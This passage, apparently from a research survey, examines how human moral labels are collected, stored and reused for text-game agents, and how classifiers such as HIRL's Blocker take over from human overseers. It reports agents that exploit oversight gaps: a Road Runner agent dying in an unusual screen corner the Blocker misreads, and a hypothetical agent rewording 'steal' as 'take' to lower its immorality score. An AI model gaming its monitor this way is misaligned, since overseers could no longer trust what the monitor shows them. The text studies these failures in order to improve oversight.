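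A designer might instead send people the samples the model is uncertain about. That works best if people are uncertain about the same ones. *When Proxy Agents Disagree, Do Humans Mirror?* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, also presented at AAAI in 2026) compared human and model uncertainty on 600 everyday moral dilemmas. Each of 200 people answered yes or no to 300 dilemmas, so roughly 100 people answered each one. The language model DeepSeek-V3 answered all 600. The researchers measured human uncertainty by how much the participants' answers varied, and the model's by how close its probability of answering "yes" was to one half.

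DeepSeek-V3's uncertainty about a dilemma tended to be either very high or very low. People's uncertainty was generally higher and more evenly spread. It also differed less between dilemmas on which the model's uncertainty differed greatly.

The paper gives correlations only for a much smaller model, BERT, which is closely related to HuMAL's prior. After training on the answers of 120 participants, BERT's uncertainty had practically no correlation with people's (0.01). Further training on each individual's answers, about 200 per person, raised the correlation to 0.13. The ETHICS paper reported a somewhat better result for RoBERTa-large, whose uncertainty separated about 1,000 disputed Reddit stories from clear ones with an AUROC of 69%.

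HuMAL asks only one person, who may have no doubt about a question that divides people. On such questions, a prior trained on majority opinion is most likely to be wrong about a particular user. If the model is confident anyway, a filter based on uncertainty won't send the question to the user, and the agent will follow the majority's view without the user finding out. Methods that choose questions by how informative the answer is expected to be usually start from the model's own probabilities, so they can miss the same questions.

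## Storing labels so that no question is asked twice

HuMAL would keep asking the same questions if it had no record of the answers. A very good run can stay in the trajectory buffer for many rounds, until better runs or a newer run that ties with it replace it. If a run stayed for all 17 rounds and the moral prior flagged five of its samples, the person would rate those five samples every round, for a total of 85 ratings. Shi avoids this by storing a hash of every labelled sample.

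### How the lookup works

A hash function gives identical texts the same fixed-length code, and a good one gives a completely different code if even one letter changes. HuMAL can keep the codes of all rated samples in a table and request a rating for a new sample only if its code isn't there. The code also determines where in the table to look, so a lookup takes about as long with a million entries as with ten.

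Two different samples could get the same code by chance, and then the person would never see one of them. With 64-bit codes and the 1,048 labels of Shi's human study, the chance of any such collision is only about 3 in 100 trillion. With so few labels, comparing the full texts would work just as well.

Shi could have measured the hash's share of the saving at no extra cost by counting the successful lookups.

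### The same theft through another door

A HuMAL sample includes the previous observation and action, so the same theft can produce different hashes. In these two invented samples, the agent commits the theft after entering the room from different sides.

| | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| Previous observation | You are in the kitchen. A passage leads west. | You are in the cellar. A staircase leads up. |
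| Previous action | go west | go up |
| Current observation | You are in the living room. A brass lantern is on the table. | You are in the living room. A brass lantern is on the table. |
| Action | take lantern | take lantern |
| Hash (invented) | 7c1e09 | b04fa2 |

The kitchen and the cellar don't affect whether the theft is wrong, but they change the code, so the person has to judge the theft twice. A room with four entrances could lead to four questions, and several more if the game shortens a room's description after the first visit, as many text adventures do.

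HuMAL could instead hash only the current observation and the action, which would give both samples the same code. But suppose the previous observation in a third sample reads: "The old man asks you to fetch his lantern from the living room." Taking the lantern is now a favour to its owner. With the shorter hash, the favour and the theft would share a code, so HuMAL would reuse the person's rating of whichever came first for the other.

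### Grouping similar samples

A more flexible remedy is to measure how similar two samples are. A language model can turn each sample into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. HuMAL could then group samples whose similarity to each other exceeds some threshold, ask about one from each group and apply the answer to the rest.

It could also use similarity only to choose a varied set of questions, without copying any answers. Robotics researchers have developed methods for this, called batch active learning. When active learning picks one question at a time, the person has to wait after every answer while the computer updates its model. Picking several at once avoids that wait, but the questions with the highest individual scores are often near copies of each other. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of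 Reward Functions*, developed several approximate ways of choosing a good batch. They report that their algorithm learned reward functions in simulated robot tasks from only a few questions, which it computed quickly.

In their later work, Biyik and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, added a method based on determinantal point processes. In its simplest form, such a process selects a set of samples with a probability proportional to the determinant of their similarity matrix. For two samples with similarity s, on a scale from 0 to 1, the determinant is

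1 − s².

Suppose samples A and B are both thefts with a similarity of 0.95, and sample A has a similarity of 0.3 to an attack on a troll. The determinant is 0.0975 for the two thefts and 0.91 for sample A and the attack, so the process is about nine times as likely to choose the second pair as the first. If sample B misses this batch, it can still enter a later one, so a bad similarity score only delays the question. Grouping is riskier because sample B would get sample A's rating without anyone having looked at B.

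Two samples can have nearly the same words and still differ morally. "The troll raises his axe" and "The troll drops his axe" differ by one word, but attacking the troll is self-defence in the first case and an assault on a disarmed opponent in the second. An embedding might well place these two sentences closer together than the lantern thefts, whose wording differs more.

It would also be hard to set the right level of similarity by asking people. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators compared pairs of responses on a five-point scale. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's α, was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Their ratings of meaning were still within one point of each other in 81.5% of comparisons, but a grouping rule needs a cutoff, and a difference of one point can decide whether the person sees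 a sample.

### How often people change their answers

Even when a question is an exact repeat, reusing the stored label assumes that the person would give the same answer again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking participants which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, three meant to be easy and three meant to divide people. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their features to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise.

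In the larger of two studies, with 52 participants in the analysis, people gave their own most common answer at least 99% of the time for easy pairs and 86 to 88% of the time for divisive ones. In the smaller study, with 19 participants, only one pair really divided people, and they gave their usual answer to it 90% of the time. Based on the tables, people therefore departed from their usual answer to divisive pairs 10 to 14% of the time, although the range in the abstract is 10 to 18%.

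If someone gives their usual answer to a question 86% of the time, and each answer is independent of the others, two of their answers will differ with a probability of 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24%. This is higher than the 14% chance that a single answer differs from their usual one.

Participants don't seem to have changed their answers because they were rushing. In the larger study, they took 11 to 14 seconds on average to give their unusual answers and 9 to 10 seconds to give their usual ones. They also changed their answers most on pairs where their other choices implied that both patients had nearly equal priority. Boerstler and colleagues mention similar figures from a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in which 8 to 20% of participants changed their minds about whether someone should sacrifice a few people to save others.

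In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar kidney study with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20% of the time, and changed it more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. The true rate may be higher, because another 823 people passed the attention checks but completed fewer than three sessions, and they may have been less consistent.

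Keswani and colleagues also trained a model on each participant's choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since no model can predict an answer that a person gives more or less at random. But for the least stable group, the error rate also rose with the number of questions since training, and the rise was clear in three of four comparisons. Constant noise would make the error rate higher but wouldn't make it rise over time, so some of these people's preferences had probably shifted. The researchers couldn't tell from the choices alone whether people had thought further about the question or just become tired.

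A stored label can therefore be out of date as well as mistaken. It is unclear how often labels would go out of date in HuMAL, because Shi's participants rated single actions and could choose a neutral rating, while participants in the kidney studies had to choose between options. Many changes in ratings would do little harm, because the moral prior probably learns only whether a rating is negative, not how negative.

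Feedback can also shift people's moral choices. In *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025), participants chose which of two groups of hostages to save. Each group was shown as a picture of a die with silhouettes of people inside the dots. In the first experiment, with 130 people, both groups were always the same size. Some participants got feedback that made it "correct" to save the group on the die with more dots, others got feedback favouring the die with fewer dots, and a control group got none. After 30 trials, those who got feedback had largely learned their rule, and they kept following it for 20 more trials without feedback.

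The second experiment, with 240 people, made one group larger in those last 20 trials. When the rule pointed to the smaller group, participants abandoned it and saved the larger group about two thirds of the time. The article presents this as evidence that people's morality is "continually under construction". But when the groups were equal, people had no moral reason to prefer either, so they could follow the feedback without saving fewer people. Once the choice affected how many people were saved, most of their answers followed a principle they had probably held all along. The experiments didn't repeat identical questions, so they don't measure how often people change their minds. They do show a danger of grouping questions by their text, since the written dilemma stayed the same throughout and only the numbers in the pictures changed.

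### When a second label is worth more than a new one

If a label may be wrong, one can ask for it again and take the majority answer, but each repeat uses up a question that could have covered something new. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, worked out when repeating a question is the better choice.

Let p be the probability that a single label is right. The majority of three labels is right if all three are, or if exactly two are:

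q = p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

With p = 0.8, this is 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, so three labels that are each right 80% of the time give a majority that is right 89.6% of the time. Five labels raise that to 94.2%. When labels are already good, as with p = 0.99, the gain is small because there is little error left to remove. At p = 0.5 there is no gain, and below that the majority is worse than a single label.

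Sheng and colleagues then took 12 datasets with known answers, corrupted some of the labels and trained classifiers on the result. On a dataset of mushrooms, they tested whether it was better to use each further label on an old example or a new one, when new examples cost nothing apart from the label. Relabelling old examples improved the classifier more when they started from 100 examples with p = 0.6, but labelling new ones improved it more when they started from 50 examples with p = 0.8. With only 50 examples, the classifier is limited by their number even if every label is correct, whereas a classifier that already has plenty of examples gains more from having their labels corrected.

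Relabelling does even better when the examples are expensive. With p = 0.6 and an unlabelled example costing three times as much as a label, getting five labels per example beat or matched single labelling on all 12 datasets. This reason to repeat questions doesn't apply to HuMAL, because the agent produces new samples by playing.

The choice of which examples to relabel also matters. Sheng and colleagues found that relabeling only those with conflicting labels wastes labels on a few examples and never returns to examples whose labels are unanimous but wrong. An example with only one label is always unanimous, so this approach would never find a mistake in HuMAL's stored answers.

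The probability that a majority label is wrong can be estimated without first assuming how reliable the labels are. One label leaves a 25% chance of error, three matching labels leave 6%, and two against one leaves 31%. Combining this estimate with the classifier's uncertainty to choose which examples to relabel worked best overall. When each label had a 60% chance of being correct, average accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 73.7% for relabelling every example in turn.

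These results assume that errors are independent, but Sheng and colleagues expect real labellers' errors to be correlated. Asking one person three times makes the correlation worse, because someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it, and someone who misunderstood the scene may misunderstand it again. A personal label also has no external truth to match, so "right" can only mean the answer the person would usually give. If someone gives that answer 86% of the time, the majority of three independent answers would match it 94.7% of the time.

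### When a stored answer is safe to keep

Skipping a repeated question loses no information if the sample contains everything that matters to the verdict and the person would give the same verdict again. People would probably repeat their verdicts on clear wrongs, since they almost never changed their answers to the easy kidney pairs. But the sample may leave out something that matters. If an owner gave permission before the sample begins, taking the item can produce the same hash as stealing it.

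An error becomes permanent when the person gives an unusual answer in a close case, because the hash stops the question from being asked again. In the invented round from *Zork1*, one neutral rating raised the agent's chance of taking the lantern from 0.7% to 99.4%. If that rating was a mistake, the agent will keep taking the lantern, and the person won't be asked to rate that sample again.

A person who rates a theft wrongly could still correct the mistake when asked about the same theft through another door, because the system asks about any scenario with a different hash. Near-duplicates that look like a waste of labels therefore give the person an accidental second chance. Grouping them would remove that chance and apply the mistaken rating to the whole group.

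A deliberate check would be more reliable. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes the standard way to measure annotators' consistency as having them label some items again after a delay, which is slow and costly. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) presents a software tool that calculates this self-agreement and combines it with agreement between annotators to score reliability. HuMAL has only one rater per agent, so it could use only self-agreement.

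A check that repeats 5% of the 1,048 labels would add only 52 questions, about three per round, and take about nine minutes in total at 10 seconds each. If the person gave their usual answer 99% of the time, about one of the 52 pairs of answers would differ. At 86%, about 12 would. The hash could then keep blocking repeats for a consistent rater, while an inconsistent one would get further questions about ratings that contradict the prior and about actions the agent takes often.

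## Human Intervention RL: a classifier that takes over from a human overseer

A stored answer covers only exact repeats of its question. To judge new cases in a person's place, a system has to generalise from the answers, and somebody has to decide when it generalises well enough for the person to stop. HuMAL has no rule for that decision, but an earlier method, Human Intervention RL (HIRL), does. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) introduced HIRL, in which a person watches an agent for a few hours and blocks its worst actions. A classifier trained on the person's decisions then takes over.

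Human Intervention RL was designed to let an agent learn a task without a single catastrophe, even at the start of training. A catastrophe is an action that the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances. Trial and error alone can't prevent every catastrophe, because the agent has to cause a harm, or a similar one, before it learns to avoid it.

### From blocking to a Blocker

At each step, the overseer sees the state of the game and the action the agent proposes. If the action would be catastrophic, the overseer sends a safe one to the game instead, and the agent gets a penalty in place of its reward. The system stores the state, the proposed action and whether the overseer blocked it, so every step produces a label even if the overseer does nothing. This makes labeling quick, at 0.8 seconds per label in one of the games, but if the overseer misses a catastrophic action, the system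 records it as approved.

After about 4.5 hours, the researchers paused the game and trained a neural network, the Blocker, to predict the person's decisions from the screen image and the proposed action. The Blocker blocks any action that scores above a threshold. Missing a catastrophe is much worse than blocking a harmless move, so the threshold can start very low and rise until the agent is free enough to learn the game. Once the Blocker performs well on labels it wasn't trained on, it takes over from the person, and the agent trains for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

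The classifier continues blocking actions after the person's work ends. Saunders and colleagues also trained an agent that received large penalties for catastrophes but was no longer blocked after the human phase, and it never stopped causing them. In *Pong*, the cause was forgetting. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. Attempts at catastrophic actions fell from 0.012 per episode to 0.003 when the researchers stopped the agent's learning, and to zero when they also made it always choose its most probable action.

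### Three Atari games

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | After the Blocker took over |
|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | The paddle moves close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| *Space Invaders* | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| *Road Runner* | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 with no oversight |

Without oversight, the agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The researchers chose catastrophes that a player can avert at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the games. A theft in a text adventure can also be averted at the last moment, since the agent can refrain until it types the command. But a harm that follows from a decision 50 moves earlier would be much harder to block.

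The *Pong* Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by agents that were not in its training data, including one that the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone. One person's labels can therefore work for several agents, at least when the rule is as simple as "stay away from the bottom".

*Road Runner* was harder because the agent can raise its score by dying at the right moment. It then repeats part of Level 1, where it scores more than it would on Level 2. An early Blocker prevented the usual version of this trick, and deaths were rare until the agent found another version after 16 million frames. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The researchers think the Blocker misclassified the agent's actions there because the position was unusual.

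They then searched the Blocker's 20,000 training frames for wrong labels, spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. That is a 20-fold improvement for only 20 minutes of work, though the retrained Blocker still let through about 100 deaths per million frames. One way they looked for mistakes was to check frames where the Blocker's output differed from the label, and HuMAL could check its stored ratings the same way.

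Watching all 16 million frames at 0.8 seconds each would have taken a person 148 days without a break. The overseer judged 20,000 of them, or one in 800. This is a larger reduction in human work than HuMAL's, but in *Road Runner* it led to deaths that a person watching could have blocked.

### What a rare harm costs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time C with a short formula:

C = t_human × ρ × N_cat.

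Here t_human is the average time a person takes to judge one observation, N_cat is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs in its training data, and ρ is the number of observations a person has to sit through for each catastrophe. In *Pong*, a fresh agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 observations, and 120 examples were enough:

0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds ≈ 4.4 hours.

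Once the agent has learned to avoid the forbidden zone, after some 200,000 frames, ρ rises to about 100,000. Starting with an agent that already behaves this well would give

0.8 seconds × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 seconds ≈ 111 days,

or 333 working days of eight hours. The rule is just as simple as before and the Blocker needs the same 120 examples. Nearly all the extra time goes on watching nothing happen.

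The other two terms are harder to reduce. People can't judge an observation in less than about 0.1 seconds, and even a very capable Blocker needs a reasonable number of examples. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent might need 100 million frames just to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that overseeing it would take at least a year.

The formula implies that learning from a better-behaved agent takes more human time. HuMAL's agent starts with a moral prior that already discourages some wrongs, so those wrongs should be rarer in its trajectories than in CALM's. Labeling takes the least human time while an agent still misbehaves often, so Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that look for catastrophes early in training. They did something similar in *Space Invaders*. After a person blocked the agent from shooting the left barrier, it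 stayed to the left of that barrier and rarely threatened the other two. Waiting for it to move would have taken an estimated 70 hours, so the researchers started some episodes in the middle or on the right of the screen.

Selecting samples changes the formula more directly. If a filter decides what the person sees, the number of labels per catastrophe is 1/p, where p is the filter's precision, and

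C = t_human × N_cat / p.

With no filter, p is 1/ρ and the formula reduces to the original. When harms are very rare, a filter divides the human time needed by roughly the ratio of its recall to its false-alarm rate. The high threshold in the earlier worked example flagged 34% of harmful samples and 10% of harmless ones, which would cut the human time 3.4-fold, from 111 days to 33. Getting back to 4.4 hours would require a 600-fold reduction, so a filter with the same recall could flag only about one in 1,800 harmless observations.

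HIRL can't use an imperfect filter as easily as HuMAL can, because HIRL's overseer has to stop an action before it happens. If the filter misses a catastrophe, the catastrophe occurs, whereas in HuMAL the agent has already acted and a miss means one fewer label. Saunders and colleagues therefore require that any program deciding when to call the overseer not miss any new kind of catastrophe. Where the environment can be paused, they suggest blocking every suspicious action and letting a person judge it later. A text adventure would suit this well, since nothing happens until the player types a command.

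### When is the classifier good enough?

HIRL decides whether its classifier, the Blocker, can take over by comparing it with the person on held-out labels. HuMAL justifies takeover on the grounds that the stored trajectories become more alike. This compares the agent only with itself, so it can't reveal a theft that occurs in every run. A classifier that lets thefts through would fail a held-out test, provided that the person had blocked some thefts.

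Plain agreement with the person would be a poor measure, though, because a Blocker that never blocked anything in *Pong* would still agree on 99.4% of observations. The test has to count the catastrophes the Blocker misses, and there are few catastrophes to test it on. Suppose the researchers had held out 24 of the 120 catastrophes and the Blocker had caught them all. At 95% confidence, it could still miss up to 12% of catastrophes in the long run. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 held-out catastrophes without a miss. Collecting them would require watching an untrained *Pong* agent for 11 hours, or one that has learned to avoid most catastrophes for 278 days. Rare harms therefore increase the human oversight needed to check a classifier as well as to train one.

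HuMAL could use this test with almost no extra work by recording how often the prior's verdicts match a round of ratings before retraining the prior on them. Counting the prior's misses would still require a random audit.

### Drift after the person leaves

A held-out test covers only the agent's behaviour from when the person supplied the labels. The agent keeps learning afterwards and reaches states that neither the person nor the classifier has seen. Some of these come from ordinary progress, such as reaching a new level. The corner trick in *Road Runner* is more worrying because the agent's training works against the classifier. If the classifier misses a way of dying that earns points, the agent learns to die that way more often. Saunders and colleagues describe this as a random search for adversarial examples, meaning inputs that a classifier gets wrong.

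A moral prior has the same weakness. If it penalised "steal lantern" but not "take lantern", the agent would learn to type "take lantern" instead. The prior's immorality score would fall, which would look like moral improvement even though the agent was still stealing the lantern.

Saunders and colleagues propose bringing the person back to oversee the agent again when its behaviour starts to shift. Each new phase would add 4.5 hours if it were as long as the original. The person could do less work by judging a random sample of frames instead. At the failed Blocker's average of 0.002 deaths per frame, a sample of 1,500 frames would have a 95% chance of containing at least one death and would take 20 minutes to judge. One such check per million frames would have taken 5.3 hours in total by the time the trick appeared, and about 2,000 deaths could still have happened between two checks. For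 the better Blocker, which averaged 0.0001 deaths per frame, an equally reliable check would require 30,000 frames and 6.7 hours.

### Learners that ask for help

The agent could also call the person back itself. A detector of unfamiliar states might well have detected that the agent was suddenly spending its time in a corner of the screen. Robotics researchers have developed this idea in interactive imitation learning, where a robot copies how a person does a task and can hand over control when it gets into difficulty.

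In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) have the robot ask for help when a state is novel or risky. They measure novelty by training several copies of the robot's policy on different samples of the data and checking how much the copies' actions differ. Risk is 1 − Q, where Q estimates the discounted probability that the robot will complete its task from that state. The user sets a budget, such as 1% of steps, and the robot asks for help when either measure is in the top 1% of the states it has visited. Removing either measure lowered the robot's unaided success rate at threading a ring over a peg from 73% to 49%.

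Ten people then each supervised three simulated robots for 350 steps at a time and played a card-matching game whenever no robot needed them. With ThriftyDAgger, they acted on 179 steps on average, leaving about half the session free, and the robots completed 9.2 tasks. When people had to watch all the robots and decide for themselves when to step in, they acted on 198 steps and the robots completed 5.1 tasks. ThriftyDAgger mostly saved time that people would have spent watching. In the single-robot experiment, it needed more than twice as many human actions per successful episode as the method in which a person watched constantly.

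Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the person as

B = C × (L + I),

where C is now the number of interruptions, L the time lost in switching attention, and I the time spent helping on each occasion. HIRL's formula has no term for switching. For HuMAL's 17 sessions of about 62 labels, at 10 seconds per label and with an assumed five minutes lost per session, the total is 4.3 hours. Asking for the same 1,048 labels one at a time, each with its own interruption, would take 90 hours. An agent that asks only when it needs to can therefore cost more human time than one that saves up its questions.

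Novelty can also be a poor guide to when a person would step in. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives an example from a driving simulator in which the car ahead swerves and the expert wants to take over, but the measure of uncertainty stays low. Later the measure triggers a request for help on a curve that the agent can already handle. The paper's method, AIM, instead learns to predict when the agent's action will differ from the expert's. With about 2,000 steps of expert help each, AIM's driver succeeded in 82% of tests and ThriftyDAgger's in 58%. On a navigation task, AIM succeeded more often than ThriftyDAgger (63% against 42%) while using about 400 expert steps instead of 2,000. However, the experts were trained neural networks, so these figures don't measure human time.

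AIM's approach suits moral labelling better than ThriftyDAgger's. An agent that has stolen the lantern 500 times is in a familiar state and very likely to complete its task, so under ThriftyDAgger it would not ask for help. AIM predicts whether the person would object, which could still flag the theft. However, both methods set their thresholds so that a chosen share of past states would trigger a request. This roughly determines how often the agent asks, but not whether it is safe to stop asking.

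Other recent systems also learn from past interventions. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) train a robot on how helpful earlier interventions were, and report fewer unnecessary alerts and better support for novices. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) is closer to HIRL. It trains a classifier on moments labelled by whether a person was in control. When the classifier predicts an intervention, a second network supplies a learned correction to the robot's action.

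In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) achieved the largest reported reduction in human control while training a robot arm on five tasks, such as plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel. People controlled the arm for 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54.03% under an earlier method that relies on a human operator, and the average success rate was 89.67%, compared with 83.67%. The arm still needed about as much help as before. Automatic controllers or people intervened on 56% of steps, but almost all of that help came from two controllers, one following a demonstration and the other following a task plan. When the researchers removed the task plan on two of the tasks, the robot never succeeded at either.

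Their system decides when to withdraw help by regularly leaving the robot unassisted for a short stretch and checking whether it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path. The system lengthens these stretches after the robot passes several checks and shortens them after unsafe behaviour or a large deviation. This tests the robot's current behaviour, which old labels and similar trajectories cannot do, but it needs a demonstration to compare with. There is no such path for a person's moral values, so that person would have to grade the unassisted stretches.

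The 0.77% also counts only the steps on which a person steered. On the longest task, a person controlled the arm for about 24 seconds of the 131 minutes of training. Human takeover remained the safety fallback throughout, so if someone had to watch the arm for danger, that person still spent more than two hours on the job.

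## Choosing the moral questions whose answers teach most

The answer to a morally significant question doesn't always teach the system much. In the invented round from *Zork1*, the person's condemnation of the attack on the troll didn't change how often the agent attacked, because the moral prior had already scored the attack as immoral. HuMAL selects samples by how immoral they look, so it can use many labels on questions whose answers it could have predicted. Active learning instead selects questions whose answers will probably change the system's estimate of what the person values.

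To judge this in advance, the system needs a probability for each thing the person might want. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2021) use such probabilities in *MORAL* (Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning), which is unrelated to Shi's MorAL. Their method learns one reward function for each social norm and keeps a probability distribution over how much each norm should count. It narrows that distribution by asking a person to compare pairs of trajectories.

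### From demonstrations to weights

The reward functions come from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning takes recordings of someone following a norm and searches for a reward function that would make that behaviour optimal. Peschl (2021), in *Aligning AI with Human Norms*, argues that this suits social norms because people can rarely write a norm down as a formula but mostly follow it in daily life. He concedes that many reward functions fit the same behaviour and that some are useless, such as a reward of zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour.

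Someone who stops to help everybody they meet shows that helping is good, but not how many late parcels it is worth. Peschl's method therefore gives each norm a weight and learns the weights from comparisons. A person sees two trajectories, A and B, and says which is better. For a given set of weights w, the method assumes that the person prefers A with probability

p(A ≻ B | w) = exp(w·r(A)) / [exp(w·r(A)) + exp(w·r(B))],

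where w·r(A) is trajectory A's total reward after multiplying each norm's reward by its weight. If the totals are equal, the answer is a coin flip. If A leads by 4 points, the person prefers it with a probability of 98%.

Each answer then updates the distribution:

p(w | answers) ∝ p(w) × p(answer 1 | w) × … × p(answer n | w).

Weights that predicted the answers well gain probability, and weights that predicted them badly lose it. The agent trains on the average weights, and its new runs supply further pairs to ask about. Among these pairs, the method picks the one that maximises

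min{ E[1 − p(A ≻ B | w)], E[1 − p(B ≻ A | w)] },

where E is the average over the current distribution of w. The quantity E[1 − p(A ≻ B | w)] is the share of the total probability that the answer "A" would remove, before the method rescales what is left to add up to 1. Because the rule counts only the smaller of the two values, a good question has to remove a lot of probability whichever way the person answers. The two values always sum to 1, so no question can score above 0.5.

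### An example with three candidate weights

Suppose an agent has two goals, helping people and delivering packages, and earns one point for each person helped and each package delivered. Let w be the weight on helping and 1 − w the weight on delivering. Peschl's method uses a continuous range of weights, but suppose here that w can only be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, each with a probability of one third.

The method could ask the person to compare a run that helps six people and delivers six packages with a run that helps two and delivers two. The weighted totals are 6 and 2 whatever the value of w, so all three candidates give a 98% probability that the person will prefer the first run. When the person does, the method multiplies every candidate's probability by the same number, and rescaling returns each to one third, so the label provides no information about which candidate is right.

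Now suppose one run helps ten people and delivers nothing, while the other delivers ten packages and helps nobody. The helpful run has a 0.2% chance of being preferred under the candidate 0.2, 50% under 0.5, and 99.8% under 0.8. If the person prefers the helpful run, that one answer practically eliminates the candidate 0.2, whose probability falls from 33.3% to 0.2%. The probability of 0.5 stays at 33.3%, and that of 0.8 rises to 66.5%.

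To separate the remaining two candidates, the method could ask the person to choose between a run that helps seven more people and one that delivers 13 more packages. The person would choose the package run with a probability of 95% if 0.5 is correct, and the helpful run with the same probability if 0.8 is correct. If they choose the helpful run again, the probability that 0.8 is correct rises to 97.6% after only two well-chosen answers.

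### A flaw in the rule, and the usual repair

Peschl's rule gives its highest possible score, 0.5, to a question whose answer provides no information. If the two runs are identical, every candidate gives each answer a probability of one half, so either answer removes half of each candidate's probability. Rescaling then restores the original distribution. Two runs by the same agent are seldom identical, but runs that differ only in ways that none of the norms cover would get the same score.

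A criterion called expected information gain avoids this. It measures uncertainty by entropy, H, which for a question with two possible answers is 1 bit when they are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. The expected information is

H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)].

The method favours questions whose answers it cannot confidently predict, but it discounts any uncertainty that would remain if the person's weights were known, because that part comes from the person being undecided. The table compares the two criteria before the person has answered any questions.

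| Question | Chance that the person prefers the first run, if w is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 | Score under Peschl's rule | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps and delivers more, or does less of both | 98%, 98%, 98% | 0.02 | 0 |
| Two identical runs | 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Ten more people helped, or ten more packages | 0.2%, 50%, 99.8% | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Seven more people helped, or 13 more packages | under 0.1%, 5%, 95% | 0.33 | 0.73 |

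Peschl's rule would choose the ten-against-ten question over the seven-against-13 one. Ranking by expected information reverses the order, since a person with a weight of 0.5 has no preference between ten people and ten packages and could only guess. Close calls are also the moral questions on which people most often change their answers, so a criterion that favors unpredictable answers, whatever the reason for the unpredictability, will use labels on them.

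### Twenty-five simulated answers

Peschl and colleagues tested the method in two small simulated worlds. In Emergency, an agent in a burning building has to divide its time between reaching a fire extinguisher and helping people who are lost. In Delivery, it carries packages and comes across people who need help and streets that need cleaning. The researchers used 25 questions in each world, all answered by a program with a preset preference rather than by a person. The experiments therefore show that the method can find a definite, unchanging preference, but not whether it can find a human one.

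The main baseline was the method by Christiano and colleagues, which learns a reward model from comparisons alone and was given 1,000 of them. Peschl's method used 25 answers, a fortieth as many. If watching and comparing two runs took two minutes (an invented figure), Peschl's method would take 50 minutes of a person's time and the baseline 33 hours.

The 40-fold saving can't all be credited to the choice of questions, because Peschl's method also had demonstrations and a ready-made reward for the task, while its competitor had to learn everything from comparisons. Peschl's thesis similarly attributes the advantage to mixing two kinds of feedback. The comparison with random questions isolates the effect of choosing them, but Peschl and colleagues show it only in a chart, without exact figures. It is therefore unclear how much of the saving would remain if the same method asked questions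 at random.

I suspect most of it would, because there is so little to learn. An answer to an either-or question carries at most 1 bit. If three weights have to add up to 1 and a precision of 0.05 is enough, there are 231 possible combinations, which eight perfectly informative answers could tell apart. A method that gets 25 answers could therefore identify the weights even if two thirds of the answers added no information.

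HuMAL has to adjust a whole language model and needed about 1,000 labels per person. Peschl's method needs only 25 questions because demonstrations have already taught it what helping and cleaning are. That count excludes the work of providing the demonstrations. The questions only adjust the weight given to each demonstrated value, so they can't add a value that nobody demonstrated, such as not reading other people's letters.

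### When people don't behave like the model

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people who are harder to question than a program with a fixed preference. Each simulated person chose between two cases, such as two patients who need the same kidney. Each case had 3 to 15 features with values from 1 to 10. In the basic version, the simulated person multiplied each feature's value by a fixed weight, added up the results and picked the case with the higher total. The weights were drawn at random between −1 and 1.

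After each answer, the learner fitted a linear model to all the answers so far. It then chose the next question in one of three ways. The random learner picked a pair at random. The boundary learner picked the pair its current model was least certain about. The Bayesian learner picked the pair whose answer it expected to be most informative. Keswani and colleagues gave each learner between 5 and 50 answers and checked how often its model agreed with the simulated person on 1,000 new pairs, averaging over 50 such people.

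| How the simulated person departs from the assumptions | Bayesian learner compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Changes preferences once, with 5 features | Better again within about 10 to 20 answers, in the cases reported |
| Changes preferences after 20 or 30 answers, with 10 features | Similar or worse, up to 50 answers |
| Answers unpredictably when two cases are nearly equal | Better, even with a lot of noise |
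| Uses slightly different weights for every question | About the same in most cases |
| Follows if-then rules | Similar or worse with few features, marginally better with many |
| Lets features interact, or uses features the learner can't see | Better if there are few of these, about the same if there are many |

Noise and a wrong model mostly cancel the advantage of active learning without reversing it. In those cases, a designer who chose questions carefully would waste some computing time but few of the person's labels. Active learning has a clear disadvantage when people change their minds late and there are many features to track.

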